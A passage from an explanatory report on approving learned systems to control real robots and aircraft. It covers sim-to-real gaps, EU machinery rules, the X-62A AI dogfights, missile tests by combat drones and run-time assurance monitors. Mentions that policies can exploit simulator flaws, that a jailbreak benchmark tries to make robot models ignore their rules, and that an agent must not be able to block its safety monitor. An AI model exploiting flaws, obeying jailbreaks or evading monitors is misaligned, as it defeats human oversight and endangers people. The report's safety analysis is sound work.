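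The robot also changes with use. Joints loosen and heat alters the motors. The battery's voltage drops under load, so the robot may lose power just when it tries to accelerate. A test passed in January is therefore weaker evidence of how the robot will perform in June.

People are probably the hardest part to simulate. Simulated people tend to follow preset paths and react in simple ways, and Aljalbout and colleagues warn that a policy could exploit this. If every simulated person steps out of the way, the policy can do well without learning to slow down.

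### Narrowing the gap

One remedy is to measure the real machine and correct the simulator, which engineers call system identification. They command a set of movements, record what the robot does, and adjust the simulated masses, friction and delays until the two agree. To check the result, they can feed the commands from a real run into the simulator and calculate the replay error

E = (1/T) Σ ‖s_sim − s_real‖²

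where s_sim and s_real are the simulated and real states at each of T moments. A large error means the simulator is wrong about that kind of movement. A small one is reassuring only for movements like those recorded. If the simulator's equations are wrong in kind, as when it treats a sponge as rigid, no choice of numbers will fix them, so some teams train a second model to predict the simulator's errors and correct them.

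Engineers who don't know the exact values can also vary them during training. In this method, called domain randomisation, each simulated episode might have different friction, object weight, camera position or lighting. The policy has to work across the whole range, and the engineers hope that real conditions fall within it.

Jin and colleagues measured how much each variation helped. Without randomisation, the average success rate on the real robot was about 7 per cent across their five tasks. Varying the lighting raised it to 13 per cent, the background to 15 per cent, the camera position to 21 per cent and the table height to 27 per cent. Varying all of these together, along with the clutter on the table, raised it to 38 per cent. More realistic images also helped, though the setting that needed the most computation was little better than the middle one.

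A wider range of object positions isn't always better. In *AffordSim* (2026), removing the variation in object position cut one model's real-world success rate from 50 to 10 per cent, but widening the range from 20 to 30 centimetres also lowered it, from 50 to 40 per cent. Each figure came from ten trials, so the second drop reflects only one more failure.

Randomising the scene can't make up for a policy's poor handling of real images. *FetchMan* (2026) describes a humanoid trained only in simulation to walk to an object and pick it up. It succeeded in 73.3 per cent of real attempts. The team then tried a different vision encoder, the component that turns an image into numbers the policy can use. In simulation, the replacement scored 42 per cent, compared with 67 per cent for the original. On the robot, the replacement never completed the full task. The simulation results ranked the two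 encoders correctly but gave little reason to expect that the replacement would fail completely.

A third approach lets the policy adapt on the robot. In rapid motor adaptation, a policy trains with information that only a simulator can supply, such as the ground's true friction, while a second network learns to estimate that information from the robot's recent movements. If the real floor is slippery, the second network's estimate changes and the policy adjusts the robot's steps, but neither network is retrained. Other teams continue training on the real robot, which changes the policy itself. An approver needs to know whether that training will stop before the approval tests, because if it continues, the robot will be running a policy that nobody tested.

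Developers can also train on a mixture of real and simulated data. The real data contain true friction and camera images, and the simulated data add variety that would be expensive to collect on a real robot. In *Variable-Friction In-Hand Manipulation for Arbitrary Objects via Diffusion-Based Imitation Learning* (2025), a robot hand succeeded 32 per cent of the time after training on simulated data alone, 54 per cent after training on real data alone and 71.3 per cent after training on both. *Getting Out and Getting Back* (2026) reports that the success rate rose from 52 to 86 per cent after adding about 1,500 simulated runs to 100 real demonstrations, with the largest gains in conditions that the real data didn't cover.

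Even a very small share of real data in the training mix can matter. *Sim-and-Real Co-Training* (2025) found that one robot did best when 99 per cent of the mix was simulated, but raising that share to 99.5 per cent or more cut its success rate from 95 per cent to as low as 60 per cent.

Training on simulated data can sometimes work better than training on real data. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-HLM*, generated 4,800 simulated demonstrations from 45 that people gave by steering a simulated humanoid. A model trained only on the 4,800 completed 66.7 per cent of full tasks on a real humanoid, 20 percentage points more than the same model trained on real data. But the team had rebuilt the real scene in the simulator from smartphone images, so the result is weak evidence of how well the method would work in a building that nobody has photographed.

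### Testing whether the simulator predicts reality

A simulator whose scores are too high can still help developers choose between policies, provided that the policies that do better in it also do better on the robot. To find out, testers run the same frozen policies in both, with matching starting positions and the same definition of success. Suppose three policies get these invented results:

| Policy | Success in simulation | Success on the robot | Drop |
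|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 60% | 35 points |
| B | 90% | 75% | 15 points |
| C | 85% | 70% | 15 points |

A developer who picks the policy with the highest simulated score, policy A, puts the worst policy on the robot. Policy A may have learned a quick grip that works only with simulated friction. A safety margin doesn't help, because policy A still ranks first after the average drop of about 22 points is subtracted from every simulated score.

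Researchers often summarise such comparisons with Pearson's correlation, r. It is +1 when real scores rise in a straight line with simulated ones, and near 0 when simulated scores don't help predict real ones. Here, the simulated scores differ from their average by +5, 0 and −5 points, and the real scores differ from theirs by −8.3, +6.7 and +1.7. The products of each pair add up to −50. Dividing by √50 × √116.7, the square roots of each set's summed squares, gives r ≈ −0.65, so higher simulated scores tended to go with lower real ones.

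*SimFoundry* (2026) and other projects use the mean maximum rank violation to measure how much real performance a wrong choice of policy could lose, which correlation doesn't measure. *SimFoundry* defines it by taking, for each policy, the largest real score difference between that policy and any other that the simulator ranks on the wrong side of it, then averaging these differences over all policies. If a simulator reverses policies A and B, whose real scores differ by 15 points, and A and C, whose scores differ by 10, but orders B and C correctly, the largest differences are 15 for A, 15 for B and 10 for C, which average 13.3 points. A simulator that ordered every pair correctly would score zero.

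Something similar happens with real robots, though less often than the example might suggest. *YUBI-Real2Sim* (2026) compared two policies in nine combinations of scene and task. In eight, the policy that did better in simulation also did better on the robot. In the ninth, a task with a cup, one policy succeeded 40 per cent of the time on the robot and 37.5 per cent in simulation, while the other succeeded 35 per cent of the time on the robot and 73.75 per cent in simulation. Choosing the second policy because it did better in simulation would have lowered the real success rate by only 5 percentage points, a difference that might be due to chance. The larger danger was expecting a success rate about twice as high as the real one.

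*DREAM* (2026) describes the opposite case, a simulator that ranked the policies correctly even though most of its scores were 7 to 14 points too low. Such a simulator would be good for choosing what to test next but would forecast failure rates poorly.

The most useful comparison for an approver is *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026), which ranked five robot models in three simulators and on real hardware. When testers reworded the instructions, the ranking in one simulator, VLA-Arena, matched the real one exactly. When they changed the lighting or blurred the image, the two rankings had no correlation, and the model that did best on the real robot came fourth in the simulator. A simulator that matches real results under one type of change may therefore not match them under another. The study used only five real runs for each combination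 of model, task and type of change, so some of the disagreement could be noise.

The same study checked whether simulated and real robots failed for the same reasons. On the real robot, unfamiliar objects reduced performance the most, followed by changes of layout. Only one of the simulators, REALM, reproduced that order, and it was also the best on average at ranking the models.

An approver should therefore ask for a comparison that uses the same robot, task and conditions as the grant of control would cover. It should include some weak policies, because the order of policies that are about equally good is mostly luck. It also needs enough real runs. With only 20 each, A and B in the invented example would have 12 and 15 successes, a difference that chance could easily produce. The comparison needs repeating after developers have spent months training for a high score in that simulator,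 since they may have found new ways to do well only there.

### From an instruction to a movement

Many new robots take instructions in ordinary language. Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2, from July 2026, divides the work between a reasoning model and a vision-language-action model, as Infobae's *Gemini Robotics 2 permite el control inteligente de todo el cuerpo* (2026) explains. If someone asks a humanoid to put a watering can in the green container on the bottom shelf, the reasoning model interprets the request, looks at the scene, plans the steps and tracks progress. The action model turns the camera images and the current step into movements.

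Another controller usually sits below these. In Yang and colleagues' humanoid, the learned policy outputs 66 numbers at a time, 64 describing the motion of the whole body and two for the hands. A lower controller combines the 64 body numbers with recent joint readings to set a target for each joint, and the motors move the joints toward those targets. The policy doesn't control balance directly, so swapping the lower controller could change how the robot moves even if the policy stayed the same.

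Mistakes can occur at any of these levels. The reasoning model may choose the wrong container, or think that the job is finished when it isn't. Innovation Post's *Ecco Gemini Robotics 2* reports that in Google DeepMind's tests, the reasoning model correctly placed a task's progress in one of five bands 57.4 per cent of the time. It was much better at detecting when an action should stop, with 91.3 per cent accuracy and an average timing error of 0.96 seconds. An error of that size is fine for stacking boxes but could cause a spill when pouring hot water.

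Action models often produce several movements from one image to save time. If a batch lasts half a second and the robot does not check new images until it ends, the robot will not respond for almost half a second if a hand enters the scene just after the image was taken. The robot therefore needs a separate system that can stop the arm faster than the model can.

A general model can also control many robot bodies, so each manufacturer doesn't have to start again. But the results of Google DeepMind's model vary widely with the body and the task. On Apptronik's Apollo humanoid with one type of hand, it picked up objects from a shelf 76.3 per cent of the time and from the floor 45.7 per cent. With another type of hand, it unscrewed a light bulb in 92 per cent of attempts but screwed one in only 36 per cent of the time. On a pair of fixed arms with grippers, it succeeded at precise insertion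 89.6 per cent of the time. Permission that named only the model would cover all of these cases, so a grant of control should also name the body, the hands and the task.

In November, Google DeepMind announced a successor, which *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) describes as more dexterous, reliable and safe. In a pilot project with Mercedes-Benz, robots using it sorted car parts into trays with 96 per cent success, according to kv.by's *Google анонсировала ИИ-модель Gemini Robotics 2.5*. This is the most practical result so far, but the figure is the company's own and covers one repetitive job. If the rate applies to each part, a robot that handles 1,000 parts in a shift would make about 40 errors.

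### What the safety tests measure

Google DeepMind also says that the new model raised the share of tasks completed safely by 33 per cent near obstacles and 43 per cent near people. These gains are hard to interpret without the starting rates. If half the tasks near people had been safe before, a 43 per cent relative increase would bring the rate to about 72 per cent, while a rise of 43 percentage points would bring it to 93 per cent. An approver would also need to know what counts as unsafe. Both rates are far too low for a robot in a family kitchen if "unsafe" means that it could hurt someone, but they may be acceptable if it means passing slightly closer than a cautious limit.

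Other benchmarks test a model's judgement. Google's ASIMOV-Agentic, released with Gemini Robotics 2, covers robots that plan their own actions and move through uncertain surroundings. ASIMOV-Jailbreak contains hundreds of disguised requests meant to get robot models to ignore their rules. Newer models resist more of these requests, but not all. These tests can't replace measurements on the robot itself, because a robot whose model refuses dangerous requests can still drop a pan on someone's foot while carrying out a harmless one.

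Most of the laboratory trials above measured only whether the robot finished the task. A gentle miss and a smashed glass each count as one failure, and a trial may count as a success even if the robot brushed against someone's face. Aljalbout and colleagues point out that two policies with equal success rates can differ in how dangerous their failures are. Before a trial in a home or shared workplace, testers should also record the peak force, the closest distance to a person and the number of times someone had to intervene.

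### Speed limits, fences and stop buttons

Engineers should assume in early trials that the policy will sometimes do the wrong thing. Limiting speed is the simplest protection, because the energy of a moving arm is ½mv². An arm with an effective mass of 8 kilograms carries 4 joules at 1 metre per second but only 0.25 joules at 0.25 metres per second. Engineers can also cap the force of the motors, which prevents slow crushing. A force cap helps less in a fast collision, because the arm's momentum does the damage before the controller reacts. Neither limit makes a robot holding a knife safe.

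Slower movement reduces the reality gap, since delays and errors in the simulated physics matter less. This makes the trial safer, but it means that a good record at low speed is weak evidence of how the agent will perform at full speed. Anyone who wants to raise the speed limit should have to provide new results.

A fence keeps people out of the robot's reach, and a switch on the gate can stop the robot when someone opens it. Where people and robots share a space, a scanner can trigger the stop instead, if it detects people early enough. If a robot takes half a second to stop, someone walking at 1.6 metres per second covers 0.8 metres in that time, so the scanner has to trigger the stop while that person is still at least 0.8 metres beyond the robot's reach. Engineers also use virtual walls, which are software limits that keep the robot inside a set space, but these depend on accurate measurement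 of the robot's position.

An emergency stop should work through a circuit that doesn't rely on the policy or the computer running it. On a fixed arm, it can cut the power and apply the brakes. A walking humanoid that loses power may fall on the person who pressed the button, so it needs a controlled way to stop, such as crouching, and clear space around it. Robots that depend on a data link also need a rule for what to do if the link fails, and engineers commonly program them to slow gradually to a safe stop.

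These protections change how the robot behaves, and simulators often leave them out. A policy that has never met a virtual wall may keep pushing against it or start to shake. Engineers should put the same limits in the simulator and leave them on during real tests. (Aircraft developers go further with run-time assurance, in which a simpler, checked system can take over from the policy.)

### The EU Machinery Regulation

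The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023) sets health and safety requirements for machinery sold or put into service in the EU, including most factory robots. Its main rules apply from 20 January 2027 and replace a directive from 2006. The version published in June 2023 gave the date as 14 January because of a miscalculation, and a correction the following month moved this and other dates by a few days, according to IBF Solutions, a machinery-safety consultancy.

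The regulation focuses on learning systems that protect people. It defines a safety function as one that serves a protective measure and could increase a risk if it fails, and it says software can be a safety component. A European Parliament summary lists six categories of product that need independent third-party assessment. Two of them involve machine learning with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that ensures a safety function. These are safety components sold separately and machines with such systems built in.

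A learned detector that stops a robot arm when it recognises a person would normally count as a safety function. A learned policy that moves the arm from shelf to tray normally would not, but it seems to perform a safety function if the manufacturer relies on it to keep the arm clear of people. The manufacturer can avoid this by using a conventional scanner and brake to protect people instead.

The regulation doesn't define "self-evolving", as the testing company Intertek (2025) notes. The term might cover only systems that keep learning after delivery, or also the far more common ones that learn during development and are then frozen. If it covers only the first kind, most of the robots described above would avoid compulsory third-party assessment on this ground, even if a learned detector were the main thing protecting a worker. That reading is closer to the ordinary meaning of the words,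 but a frozen detector can still fail to recognise someone, so the broader reading fits the risk better.

Updates raise a similar problem. The regulation treats a digital change after sale as a "substantial modification" only if the manufacturer did not plan it, it creates a new hazard or increases a risk, and it requires certain new protective measures. A manufacturer that planned before sale to release retrained policies might therefore argue that none of them is a substantial modification. A grant of control can be stricter by ending whenever the policy changes.

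The EU's separate AI Act was also going to apply its high-risk rules to AI safety components in machines, but negotiators agreed to change that in May 2026. *What the EU AI Omnibus Deal Changes for the AI Act* (Caroli, 2026) reports that the European Parliament wanted to exempt regulated products because the Act would duplicate the heavy regulation they already faced. The final law took machinery out of the Act's direct high-risk rules and gave the Commission until August 2028 to add AI safeguards to the Machinery Regulation, according to Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*. The article objects that workers could wait two years for specific duties on matters such as training data and quality management. Third-party assessment of self-evolving safety functions will still begin in January 2027 and provide some protection in the meantime, but how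 much depends largely on how "self-evolving" is interpreted.

The regulation also exempts machines specially built for temporary research use in laboratories, which probably covers many first trials, although member states can set their own rules to protect workers. It mostly excludes aircraft, and it does not apply to weapons, seagoing vessels, or machinery specially designed for military or police use. A warehouse robot specially designed for an army is therefore exempt, although an ordinary one has to meet the requirements.

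## Flying real aircraft, from safety pilots to missile tests

Testers can stop a robot arm by cutting its power, but a jet would fall. Anyone testing learned software in an aircraft therefore needs a way to take control and correct the software's mistakes. When the US Air Force first tried such software in a full-size fighter, it relied mainly on pilots in the cockpit to do this.

### The first flights, in December 2022

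The fighter was the X-62A, or VISTA, a heavily modified two-seat F-16 at the Air Force Test Pilot School in California. Its computers can make it handle like another aircraft, so an agent meant for an uncrewed jet can make its first flight with people on board who can take control. The agent has to deal with real wind and delays, but the other aircraft's handling is still calculated, and an error in that calculation might go unnoticed until the agent flew the actual uncrewed jet.

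AlphaDogfight was the simulated first stage of DARPA's Air Combat Evolution (ACE) programme, and small drones were meant to come next. DARPA's *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) explains that the team skipped the drones and went straight to the X-62A. The programme's manager, Lieutenant Colonel Ryan Hefron, said this saved a year or more. The decision put people in the air who would otherwise have watched from the ground. But a small drone differs so much from a fighter in weight and speed that its flights would have been weak evidence of how the AI would fly one. Skipping the drones looks reasonable if the safety pilots could take over in time.

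AFRL, the Air Force's research laboratory, counted 12 flights across two programmes between 1 and 16 December 2022. ACE's agents manoeuvred a real jet at close range against computer-generated opponents. AFRL's own agents did so against a simulated adversary beyond visual range, where a pilot has to rely on sensors. Engineers could swap one agent for another in minutes, and several times both programmes finished their tests within hours of each other.

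Hefron reported no major problems but "some differences compared to simulation-based results". He did not say how large they were. For later approvers, a measurement of the difference between simulation and flight in a fighter would have been more useful than a report that the flights had gone well.

### Dogfights against a crewed F-16

The X-62A was fighting a real F-16 flown by a person less than a year after engineers first installed the AI agents. In that time, the team made 21 test flights and changed over 100,000 lines of flight-critical software, according to Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*. Flying's *DARPA Achieves Major Breakthrough with AI-Controlled Aircraft* reports that engineers retrained the AI daily and reprogrammed the jet overnight for the next morning.

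The 21 flights therefore involved more than one agent, and the policy that flew on the last day may have had almost no earlier flight time. But experience with the aircraft, the crew's procedures and the means of taking control back did build up over the campaign, and the programme can most fairly claim to have tested these.

The dogfights took place over a couple of weeks in September 2023. The team began with defensive manoeuvres and moved on to nose-to-nose attacks, in which the two jets came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. If that was their closing speed, which seems likely for a nose-to-nose pass, they were about 1.1 seconds from a collision. A safety pilot would have had only that long to see the danger, decide and act, so the pilots probably had to judge each pass well before its closest point.

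The agent also flew under rules that AlphaDogfight had not enforced. Researchers tested whether their agents complied with flight limits, collision avoidance rules and combat training rules, and DARPA reported no violations of the training rules. So the programme seems to have stopped the near-collisions seen with Falco, AlphaDogfight's winner, at least in the conditions tested.

The two pilots aboard the X-62A could disengage the AI without relying on it. Kohler reports that they never had to use the safety switch during the dogfights. This is encouraging, but it does not cover the earlier flights, and Kohler does not give the number of engagements. It also covers only the pilots' actions, so an automatic limit could have ended an engagement early without the pilots using the switch.

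Officials would not say who won. Breaking Defense's *In a ‘world first,’ DARPA project demonstrates AI dogfighting in real jet* reports that they withheld details such as the win–loss ratio for "national security" reasons. Colonel James Valpiani, who commanded the Test Pilot School, said the agents "performed well in general". Hefron argued that asking who won misses the nuance of what they had tested. He has a point about safety, since an agent can lose every fight and still fly safely. But Falco's victory depended on perfect information about its opponent, and the results over California might have shown how much of that advantage remained in a real jet. Kohler's account does not explain how the agent knew where the F-16 was.

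A later test came closer to that question. The X-62A carried an infrared search-and-track pod, a sensor that finds aircraft by their heat, and used its AI software to intercept a T-38 jet trainer playing the enemy. (*TWZ*, a defence news site, covered the flight.)

The "world first" label is also open to some doubt. Flying magazine notes that Chinese military researchers reportedly ran a similar test in March 2023, with AI operating one aircraft and a person on the ground controlling the other. If so, the American test was the first with the human opponent on board.

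The school's chief test pilot, Bill Gray, said that every lesson from the programme "applies to every task you could give to an autonomous system". That is fair for lessons about method, such as how to load new software into a jet each morning and still fly it safely. It does not extend to the agent's skill, because keeping a safe distance in a dogfight does not show that a policy can land in a crosswind.

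### How run-time assurance works

Kohler gives two reasons for the long prohibition on machine learning in aircraft: the high risk, and the lack of independent control. Run-time assurance deals with the second, because the simpler, checked system that takes over is separate from the agent. AFRL credits the X-62A's "safety trip system" with speeding up its tests but does not describe the design, so the following is the general method. It has three parts:

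1. The monitor reads the aircraft's height, speed and attitude many times a second and works out how close it is to a limit.
2. The switching rule compares the remaining room with the room that a recovery would need. If there is only just enough, it disconnects the agent.
3. The recovery controller, which engineers write in the ordinary way, flies a simple manoeuvre such as levelling the wings and pulling up.

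Suppose the jet must not go below a certain height, called the floor, and the agent puts it into a 30° dive at 250 metres per second. The jet loses 250 × sin 30° = 125 metres of height every second. If the system takes one second to react and begin the pull-up, the jet drops 125 metres in that time.

The recovery controller then pulls 5 g, which means that the wings produce lift equal to five times the aircraft's weight. One of those five only holds the jet up, leaving four to bend its path. For speed v, load n (here 5) and gravity g, the radius of the turn is

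R = v² / ((n − 1)g) = 250² / (4 × 9.81) ≈ 1,593 metres

and the height lost while the jet levels out from a dive angle γ is

R(1 − cos γ) = 1,593 × (1 − cos 30°) ≈ 213 metres

Adding the two gives 338 metres, so the recovery must start about 340 metres above the floor. The formula for R slightly overestimates the height needed for the pull-up, because gravity doesn't pull directly against the lift until the jet is level. A full calculation gives about 210 metres for the pull-up. Other simplifications make the estimate too low, because a real jet takes time to build up to 5 g, and one that is upside down must roll upright first.

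At 500 metres per second, the same dive would need about 1,100 metres, more than three times as much, because the radius grows with the square of the speed. The monitor therefore has to keep recalculating the switching height. A safety pilot doing the same job would need more room. Reacting two seconds later than the machine would add 250 metres in the first example.

Engineers also have to avoid making the takeover rule too cautious. A monitor that interrupts every steep dive will spoil the tests, and crews may want to turn it off. The monitor also needs a rule for handing control back, or the aircraft may switch rapidly between the agent and the recovery controller near the limit. Testers should count every takeover, because each one is a failure by the agent even when the monitor works and the jet lands safely.

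Some fighters already have an Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, which pulls the aircraft up when the pilot is about to hit the ground, perhaps after blacking out in a hard turn. Valpiani mentioned it as an example of automation that adds to what a pilot does. The arrangement is much the same when a learned policy flies the aircraft instead of a pilot.

### Why the agent can change overnight

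With this arrangement, the argument that the jet will stay above the floor depends on the monitor, the switching rule, the recovery controller and the aircraft's ability to pull 5 g, not on the agent's judgement. Engineers can therefore replace a policy with a completely different one without having to clear the whole aircraft again. An official told AFRL that the team could fly an agent, update it from the flight data and fly the new one within hours, without airworthiness or safety problems.

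This works only if the agent can't get around the switch. Its computer must not be able to block or delay the monitor's command, and a crash in the agent's software must not stop the monitor. The monitor also has to act before the aircraft enters a state, such as a spin, that the recovery controller can't get it out of. Engineers have to check the argument again if a new policy can do something to the aircraft that the old one could not, such as control the flaps.

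Kohler calls the changed lines of X-62A code flight-critical, and Flying says engineers updated the flight control laws, the rules that turn commands into movements of the control surfaces. A recovery controller may depend on those same laws. Neither account explains whether the overnight changes affected the parts that were supposed to protect the crew, which anyone copying the method would want to know.

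### What the monitor can't catch

This kind of monitor protects only against the hazards its designers specified. It checks minimum altitude, speed, boundaries and perhaps nearby aircraft. If the agent mistakes a friendly jet for an enemy and flies smoothly into firing position, every number the monitor checks is normal. Engineers could add useful limits, such as forbidding firing outside a zone or without an operator's command. But to detect a wrong target, the monitor would have to identify targets better than the agent does, and then it would no longer be a simple, verified system.

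Limits can also conflict. A jet may need to pull up to avoid a hill just as another aircraft passes overhead, and a recovery controller built to avoid only the ground could steer it into the other aircraft. Designers have to decide which danger takes priority or build a controller that handles both, which is more complicated and harder to check.

The monitor also depends on accurate information. If the jet in the worked example is 20 per cent heavier than the weight stored in its computer, the same lift gives only about 4.2 g. The pull-up then takes about 270 metres instead of 213, and the jet goes almost 60 metres below the floor even though every part of the system works as designed.

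On 6 April this year, a YFQ-42A, an American combat drone built by General Atomics, crashed shortly after take-off in the California desert. Nobody was hurt, but the aircraft was lost. The company traced the accident to an autopilot calculation involving the aircraft's weight and centre of gravity, as Ryan reports in *YFQ-42A Back In Flight Test Program*. The company's president told *Aviation Week* that the fault lay in a newly designed autopilot for the prototype (*General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap*).

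This explanation comes from the manufacturer, which does not blame a learned policy. It should still worry an approver, because the software underneath the agent can also destroy the aircraft, and run-time assurance usually relies on that software to fly the recovery. A jet that has just taken off also has very little height in which to recover.

### Production before the missile tests

The YFQ-42A, one of the Air Force's two Collaborative Combat Aircraft, has no cockpit for a safety pilot. An Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) official described uncrewed flights as the "final validation", after tests in a digital environment and on the X-62A. Shield AI supplied agents for the X-62A and now offers software for the uncrewed jets, which may not use the same policies.

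After the crash, General Atomics changed the software and the Air Force resumed flights in May. In June, two months after the crash, the Air Force awarded production contracts for both the YFQ-42A and Anduril's YFQ-44A, though neither had yet fired a missile. By July, Anduril had joined Shield AI and Collins Aerospace in competing to supply the jets' autonomy software, according to Breaking Defense's *In first, Air Force fires live shot off CCA wingman drone* (2026). The Air Force had therefore committed to the airframes while the choice of software was still open.

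Doing it in that order is defensible, since the airframes are meant to accept different software and factories take a long time to start up. The programme's cost goal, a third of the price of an F-35A, is still about $28 million per aircraft. But producing aircraft creates pressure to use them. General Atomics' *GA-ASI and USAF Complete Weapons Shot Using YFQ-42 CCA* (2026) says the company is building aircraft with its own money while the government's funding plans mature. That gives the company a strong interest in a quick approval.

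The Air Force is also looking for ways to decide sooner whether to field the jets. During an exercise at Creech Air Force Base in Nevada, its Experimental Operations Unit flew them alongside crewed aircraft, outside the usual test environment, while independent operational testers observed. The testers' commander said such exercises could supply data for fielding decisions "well ahead of the normal process", according to MeriTalk's *Air Force Tests Collaborative Combat Aircraft in Operational Exercise*. Exercises with ordinary crews can reveal problems that test pilots would avoid without thinking. Conditions are also harder to control, so a good result may be difficult to interpret.

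### Who decided what in the 2026 tests

| Event | What the software did | What a person decided | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| July: YFQ-44A fires an AIM-120 | Took in a target's track and ran the firing sequence | To engage that target | Digital |
| October: F-22 pilot directs a YFQ-44A | Turned broad directions into manoeuvres and simulated combat tasks | Which directions to give | None disclosed; the combat was simulated |
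| November: YFQ-42A fires an AIM-120 | Carried out the operator's command | To release the missile | Digital |
| December: Emerald Flag exercise (planned) | Finds threats and shares their tracks with crewed fighters | Whether to attack, and with which aircraft | Simulated threats |

Anduril gives the most detailed description of the July test. The YFQ-44A took off, the company's Lattice software "ingested a target track", an operator ordered the aircraft to engage, and it fired. "Ingested" means that the software received the target's position from somewhere else. The target was digital, so it had no heat or metal for the jet's own sensors to find. La Nouvelle Tribune's *US Air Force* (2026), a French-language account, turns Anduril's statement into a claim that the software spotted the target, which would be a much bigger achievement.

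The missile left the aircraft and flew, but an Air Force spokesperson called it inert, as Stassis reported in *Air Force completes first-ever CCA live-fire test with Anduril YFQ-44A* (2026). This usually means it carried no live warhead. The Air Force's chief of staff, General Kenneth Wilsbach, said the missile "was tracking the target". Presumably it followed position updates sent over a data link. The test is therefore decent evidence that an operator's command can travel through the software to the missile and that the missile separates safely. It provides almost no evidence about whether the aircraft can find an enemy or tell it from a friend.

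In its press release about that test, the U.S. Air Force said that the decision to release a weapon "remains exclusively with a human operator", but General Dale White said in the same document that the aircraft could run the firing sequence "autonomously within pilot-defined parameters". Both can be true if the parameters specify one target aircraft and the pilot has just approved the shot, but they would be hard to reconcile if a pilot could set an area and a time limit and let the jet choose the target. Anduril's account of the July shot fits the first case.

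In November, the YFQ-42A fired an AIM-120 from its internal weapons bay, again at a digital target over the Mojave Desert (Stassis, *YFQ-42A Vengeance becomes first CCA to fire air-to-air munition*, 2026). Launching from a bay is mechanically harder because the doors have to open in the airflow and the missile has to drop clear. The bay also hides the missile from radar, which Rogoway considers a possible selling point over the YFQ-44A (*YFQ-42A Vengeance Fires Its First Missile*, 2026).

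Before the launch, the team ran much the same inert-missile checks on the jet as the YFQ-44A had undergone. Airforce Technology's *YFQ-42 CCA launches AIM-120 from internal bay* describes these checks as the foundation for the live shot. The Air Force has said less about who did what during the launch, so the table's entry for the human decision is based on the programme's general rule. On the published evidence, the November test was progress for the aircraft but gave its software no new authority.

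Also in November, Stassis reported in *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers* (2026) that Shield AI's Hivemind had flown several of the jets together for the first time and carried out tactics for fighting beyond visual range. Formation flying adds a hazard that a single jet doesn't have, because a neighbouring aircraft, unlike a floor, moves, and its own monitor may make it dodge in the same direction.

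Emerald Flag, a large exercise run from Eglin Air Force Base in Florida, is supposed to combine these elements. According to La Opinión's *Estados Unidos pondrá a prueba sus drones de combate autónomos* (2026), the jets will fly with F-16s, F-22s and F-35s, locate simulated threats and share their positions, and a pilot or authorised operator will be able to assign the attack to a drone or a crewed fighter. By 3 December, flight trackers had followed two aircraft of each type to Florida, but the Air Force had not announced any results.

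In September, Lieutenant Colonel Lyndon Bartlett, the Experimental Operations Unit's director of operations, described modest expectations for the exercise (Trevithick and Altman, 2026, *USAF ‘Fighter Drones’ Fly Cross-Country To Their First Large Scale Exercise*). He said it would be small and would be the first live demonstration of the whole chain from start to finish. One thing to learn, he said, was "Does the button I push to say 'target' work properly?" His question suggests how early this work is. The Air Force ordered the aircraft into production six months before it planned to try that button in a large exercise.

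### Real targets and a Swedish fighter

Other countries' drones have already shot down physical targets. In late November 2025, Turkey's Kizilelma drone shot down an aerial target with a radar-guided missile. On 9 December, an Australian MQ-28 Ghost Bat, made by Boeing, destroyed a fighter-class target drone with an AIM-120, the same type of missile that the Americans later fired at digital targets. A physical target, unlike a digital one, tests the missile's own radar and the last seconds of its flight. It still doesn't test identification very well, since the target drone is likely to be the only target on the range.

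Sweden's approach is closer to the X-62A's, with a pilot on board. Saab announced in June 2025 that an agent called Centaur, made by the German company Helsing, had flown a Gripen E fighter on three flights between 28 May and 3 June. Centaur manoeuvred the jet in fights beyond visual range and signalled to the pilot when to fire. On the third flight, the opponent was a real Gripen D.

The Gripen E is a production fighter, whereas the X-62A is a one-off research aircraft equipped for this sort of test. Saab could fly Centaur on the Gripen partly because it keeps the aircraft's flight-critical software separate from its tactical software, so engineers can change the tactical software without clearing the flight-critical software again. This separation serves much the same purpose as the boundary around the agent in run-time assurance. Centaur also only recommended the shot, so the pilot could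 refuse a poor recommendation. Three flights are too few to show how often the recommendations were good.

### Civil certification

None of these aircraft had to meet the standard for an airliner. The US Air Force can accept more risk over an empty desert, with trained crews, than a regulator can for paying passengers. When the dogfights became public in April 2024, Valpiani said there was no pathway to flight certification for an aircraft controlled by machine learning.

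Regulators expect a developer of conventional flight software to write down what each part must do, trace the code back to those requirements and test it against them. Nobody can trace the numbers in a learned policy to requirements in that way. European and American regulators also look for a probability of around one in a billion per flight hour for a failure that could destroy a large airliner. The X-62A's 21 flights would be far too few to support such a figure, even if the software had stayed the same throughout.

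The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has gone furthest in writing guidance. The second edition of its concept paper on machine learning, from 2024, covers systems that assist or work with a person. In it, EASA asks developers for evidence about their training data, the learning process and how well users can understand the output. The agency left more autonomous systems and reinforcement learning, the method that produced Falco, for later.

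The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) published a roadmap the same year. It separates systems that stop learning before they enter service from systems that keep learning in use, and treats the second kind as a harder problem. An agent retrained every night and frozen every morning fits neither category well. It doesn't learn in flight, but each day's version is new, and ordinary certification would cover only the version the regulator had examined.

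Run-time assurance could also help civil developers, who could hold the monitor and recovery controller to the strictest standard and accept less evidence about the learned part. The standards body ASTM International has published a practice for designing aircraft systems this way. The approach suits functions where a safe fallback exists, such as climbing away from terrain, but it suits landing less well because there may be no simple manoeuvre that is clearly safe close to the runway.

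The FAA, the civil regulator, restricts where and when uncrewed aircraft can fly, including military ones. To fly the four jets about 1,785 miles from Nevada to Florida for Emerald Flag, the Air Force would have needed several clearances, according to Trevithick and Altman, who think crewed chase planes surely flew alongside.

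## Sending ships to sea without a crew

An uncrewed ship may be at sea for weeks with nobody close enough to replace a filter, whereas an uncrewed jet lands after a few hours and mechanics can inspect it. The ship also shares the water with tankers, trawlers and yachts. Their crews may not know that software is steering it, and they expect it to follow the same collision rules as everyone else.

### Machinery that no one can repair

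On an ordinary ship, engineers clear blocked filters, stop leaks and restart pumps. Without engineers on board, a fault that takes ten minutes to fix can end the voyage. DARPA's *NOMARS At-Sea Demo*, a log of trials with a ship designed to sail without a crew, describes reliability without people on board as "the new hardest problem".

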